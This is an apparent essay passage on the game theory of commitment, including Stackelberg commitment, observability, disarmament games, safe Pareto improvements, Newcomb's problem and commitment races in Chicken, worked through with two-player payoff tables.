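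Committing to the right mixed strategy can't hurt Abdullah, roughly because he can always commit to what he would have played anyway. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a player who commits this way does at least as well as in the game's Nash equilibria. Committing to a single option is riskier, since a player who visibly commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every time.

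For random two-by-two games, we can compare all this with the earlier figures, again using evenly spread payoffs and equal weights on all equilibria. Committing to the best mixed strategy helps Abdullah in about 33% of games, against 12% for a blind deletion and 21% for the best available one:

- In half of all games, Benjamin has a dominant column. He plays it whatever Abdullah commits to, so commitment is worth nothing.
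- In a quarter, neither player has a dominant option, and commitment always helps. If there are three equilibria, Abdullah can secure his favourite. If the only equilibrium is mixed, he can keep almost the same probabilities and shift them just enough to tip Benjamin towards the column that suits Abdullah.
- In the last quarter, which includes Conitzer's table, only Abdullah has a dominant option. Commitment helps in about three of these games out of ten.

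Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, measures the gain from commitment as the payoff with commitment divided by the payoff without. (In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds.) In Conitzer's table this ratio is 2 for committing to a single option and 2.5 for committing to a mixed strategy, but it has no upper limit even in two-by-two games. If Abdullah's payoffs were 0.01 at (U, L), 0.99 at (D, R) and 1 at (U, R), committing to D would multiply his payoff by 99.

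If n drivers each choose a route, and the time on every road is proportional to the number of drivers using it, a driver who commits to a route before the others can divide their own travel time by at most n. Letchford's two-driver example comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Without commitment, both drivers share one slow road, and each takes about 2 hours, say. Suppose the first driver commits to a slightly longer route that also crowds a second road the other driver needs. The crowding is just enough to push the other driver onto a separate road, and the first driver's time falls to about 1 hour.

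Extreme examples reveal little about ordinary games, so *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) also averages over randomly drawn tables. This is similar to niplav's approach, but the paper measures how much a player gains, not just how often.

### Whether the other player can see it

All of these gains assume that Benjamin observes the commitment perfectly and at no cost. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking eliminates the advantage of committing. In Conitzer's table, for example, if Benjamin is sure that Abdullah has committed to D, he has no reason to pay to look, so he plays R. But if Benjamin won't look, Abdullah does better by secretly keeping U and playing it, which gets him 3 instead of 2. Benjamin can work this out, so he expects U and plays L, and both get 1.

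A little noise has a similar effect. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player sees the first move slightly imperfectly. If Benjamin is certain that Abdullah will play D but then seems to see U, he will assume he misread the move and play R anyway, which again tempts Abdullah to play U.

These results depend on players never making mistakes. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for example if they sometimes choose worse options, but less often than better ones. Benjamin then can't be sure what Abdullah has done without looking, so looking is worth something to him.

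This suggests a better answer to the reader's question. If Abdullah can choose whether to give up U, Benjamin has to check whether he has, but a well-known law that bans U for everybody makes checking unnecessary. Under a minimum wage, for example, an employer doesn't need to find out whether a particular applicant has committed to refusing low pay.

Often the other player can see part of what someone does. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the example of a guard who may stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. An observer can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the remaining time. Here is one of Conitzer's tables, with Abdullah as the player who can build a reputation:

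| | Benjamin: L | Benjamin: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah: a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Abdullah: b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Abdullah: c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Abdullah: d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, Abdullah plays a, which is dominant, Benjamin replies with R, and Abdullah gets 2. Committing to b would give him 6, and committing to an equal mix of a and b would give him 6.5. Now suppose Benjamin can't tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b isn't credible, because a always gives Abdullah more and looks the same to Benjamin. Abdullah does best by becoming known for playing d half the time and a the other half. If Benjamin also plays L and R equally often, neither can gain from a deviation the other wouldn't notice, and Abdullah gets 3.5.

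Conitzer then generated 1,000 random games for each setting and varied how many groups of options the other player could tell apart. Going from one group to two provided most of the value of full commitment, but this isn't guaranteed. Conitzer also constructed games in which blurring a single distinction destroys nearly all the value, and others in which a single distinction provides nearly all of it.

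This research is used in security. Letchford describes software that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. The airport commits to a mixed strategy by following it day after day, where a would-be attacker can observe it.

### Disarming in turns

Giving up "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma only exposes the player who does it. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, show that this can change if each player has one more option, which they call "painful":

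| | Benjamin: cooperate | Benjamin: defect | Benjamin: painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Abdullah: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Abdullah: painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is still dominant for both, so each gets 1. If Abdullah gives up "defect", Benjamin still prefers to defect and Abdullah's best reply is "painful", so each gets 0.5. If Benjamin then gives up "defect" as well, cooperating becomes dominant for both players, and each gets 3.

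Abdullah disarms because he expects to end up with 3 instead of 1. Benjamin then continues because that gets him 3, while stopping would get him 0.5. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, he would stop there and get 4. He can't do that when "Painful" is available, even though neither player uses "Painful" in the end.

niplav's procedure would count Abdullah's step as a failure, since it lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0.5. It looks at one deletion at a time, so it can't detect a deletion that hurts at first and makes a better one possible later.

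In general, a sequence of removals works if no player, on his turn, could guarantee himself more by stopping than he'll get at the end. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any such sequence leads to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with only three rounds of removal. This means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Players can also disarm partially, by lowering the maximum probability with which they may defect. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, this fails if everyone knows which disarmament step is last. The player who should take that step gains nothing from it and won't take it. The step before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step, so no one disarms at all.

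Deng and Conitzer avoid this by tossing a weighted coin after every step. With probability δ, disarmament stops and the players play the game with whatever limits they have reached. Each step multiplies a player's limit by a factor k. The plan holds together if δ ≤ 2/3 and

1/(3(1 − δ)) ≤ k < 1.

If δ is 0.1, for instance, a player can cut his limit to as little as 37% of its previous value in one step. If he cut it further, the other player would do better to stop and take advantage. As δ approaches zero, both expected payoffs approach 3. In other two-player games, the same approach lets the players obtain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each more than he could guarantee himself, or something better for both. The hard part in practice is proving to the other side that one will defect no more than, say, one time in five.

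### Improvements that don't depend on the equilibrium

Deng and Conitzer ask what players can reach in some equilibrium, and niplav averages over all equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare games without choosing an equilibrium. They call a change to a game a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone, and makes someone better off in at least one case. They assume that players never use an option if another always gives them a higher payoff, so deleting it doesn't affect how they play. They also assume that people play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

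In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is worth less to both. By default, Alice puts in loopholes and Bob insists on simplicity. If Alice credibly gives up loopholes, Bob accepts a more flexible contract. They still have to bargain, but every combination of demands now raises each one's payoff by exactly 1, so we can tell that both gain without predicting how the bargaining will go. Two medium demands give them 5 each instead of 4, and a breakdown gives them 2 each instead of 1.

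Deleting U from Conitzer's table passes this test. Before the deletion, eliminating dominated options leaves only the outcome where both players get 1. After it, play moves to an outcome where they get 2 and 1. Deleting "swerve" in Chicken fails the test because Benjamin may end up worse off, though it is safe for Abdullah, who gets the highest payoff in the table.

In random two-by-two games, a blind deletion is a safe Pareto improvement in one game out of 24 (about 4%), while it raises both players' average payoffs in 7.5% of games. It is a safe improvement for Abdullah alone in one game out of 12 (about 8%), compared with 12% on niplav's measure. Unlike the figures based on averages, the safe-improvement figures are the same for every continuous distribution of payoffs.

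Safety is hard to check in large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a given deletion is a safe Pareto improvement is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, even if only one player loses one option. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks of points and links are the same apart from the names of the points. No known method is fast for all networks, but most researchers think the problem is easier than NP-complete problems. It comes up here because checking a deletion may require finding out whether the remaining game matches the original under some renaming of the options.

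Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even if only one player disarms. Both results also hold for a Petra who only wants to help Abdullah. They describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the table, so they aren't an obstacle for tables as small as niplav's. A computer can try all 518,400 ways of renaming the rows and columns of a six-by-six table.

### Should an ideal agent regret an option?

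Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* touches on Newcomb's problem, where an extra option seems to hurt even a perfect reasoner. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only B, and nothing otherwise. Because the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both seems to yield $1,000 more whatever is in B. But people who reason this way usually find B empty, and they would have done far better without the option of taking both.

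Yudkowsky argues that an ideal agent who at first may take only box B shouldn't regret gaining the option of taking both, because it can still take only B. He sees regret as a sign of "fighting your own ritual of cognition", that is, of knowing that your own way of reasoning will pick the worse choice. Defenders of taking both boxes answer that the money is already in place and that the predictor rewards people who would leave $1,000 behind. They think someone can choose rationally and still wish the option had never existed.

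Abdullah's position in Conitzer's table is similar, since Benjamin's choice depends on what he expects Abdullah to do. If Benjamin can reliably tell how Abdullah will play, Abdullah can keep U, resolve never to use it, and get 2. The argument about the lone chooser then applies to whole policies, because Abdullah can achieve anything he could with fewer options by ignoring the extra ones. But if Benjamin assumes that anyone who has U will play it, Abdullah gets 0 even if he resolves not to use it, and he is right to regret having U, however well he reasons. So an extra option can harm even an ideal agent if others can't tell that the agent won't use it.

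Software might make such resolutions visible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention research on program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses. Abdullah's program could keep U available while Benjamin's program verified that Abdullah's would never play it.

### Racing to commit

If binding oneself first wins the game, both players will want to do it. Suppose that each driver in Chicken can throw away his steering wheel before the start, and that they decide simultaneously. If only one does it, the other sees this and swerves. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each. Let q be the probability that Benjamin throws his wheel away. Abdullah's expected payoffs are

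- from throwing his away: −10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 11q
- from keeping it: −1q − 0.1(1 − q) = −0.1 − 0.9q

These are equal when q is about 0.11. In the equilibrium where both drivers use this probability, each gets about −0.2 and they crash in about 2% of games. Both the loss and the crash rate are twice as high as when neither driver could remove his wheel. There are also equilibria in which just one driver throws his wheel away, but nothing determines which driver it will be. So an option that would guarantee a driver victory if only he had it can leave both drivers worse off when both have it.

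If the drivers don't have to decide simultaneously, each has a reason to act first, and so to spend less time thinking about what the other might do. This is a commitment race. Reversible commitments would prevent some crashes, but they offer less protection. If Benjamin knows that Abdullah can refit his wheel, Benjamin can throw away his own and wait for Abdullah to give in.

People who worry about commitment races often have AI systems in mind, because software might make binding commitments very quickly, and others might be able to inspect them. niplav's post draws no conclusion about AI, and its only connection with the subject is that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote most of the simulation code.

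One proposed escape is for agents to be updateless, which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their situation. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes only box B. In Chicken, it might have chosen never to swerve for an opponent who throws away his steering wheel to win. It then drives straight even after seeing him do it, and gets −10. An opponent who foresees this gains nothing by committing first, so neither driver needs to rush to commit.

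But Benjamin may be updateless too. If he would have chosen in advance to ignore such threats, both drive straight on and crash. The policy an agent would have chosen also depends on what it believed at the start. An agent that expected most opponents to back down would have picked an aggressive policy, and two agents like that do badly against each other. Updatelessness can protect an agent from opponents who adapt to its policy, but it doesn't determine which of two stubborn agents should adapt.

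Conditional commitments, in which each player's promise depends on the other's, avoid some of this rigidity. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves that with suitable commitments of this kind, two players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least what he could guarantee himself. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee himself −1 by swerving, so the two drivers can reach a peaceful draw or a win for either one, but they still have to agree on which.

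Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how players might reduce the damage without agreeing on a winner. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two announcements give each country 2, and two navies give each −10. The countries agree to write down their choices first and let the result determine what they do, using a coin or another random device that both can observe. If both write "navy", for example, they toss a coin to decide between fighting and sharing the seaway, which is worth −4 to each on average. By mixing in other joint actions, they can also raise the loser's payoff from 0 to 2 and the payoff from two announcements from 2 to 3.2, while the winner still gets 5. Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, which leaves each country's incentives unchanged, so both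 may still write "navy", but they then lose less on average than they would have without the agreement.
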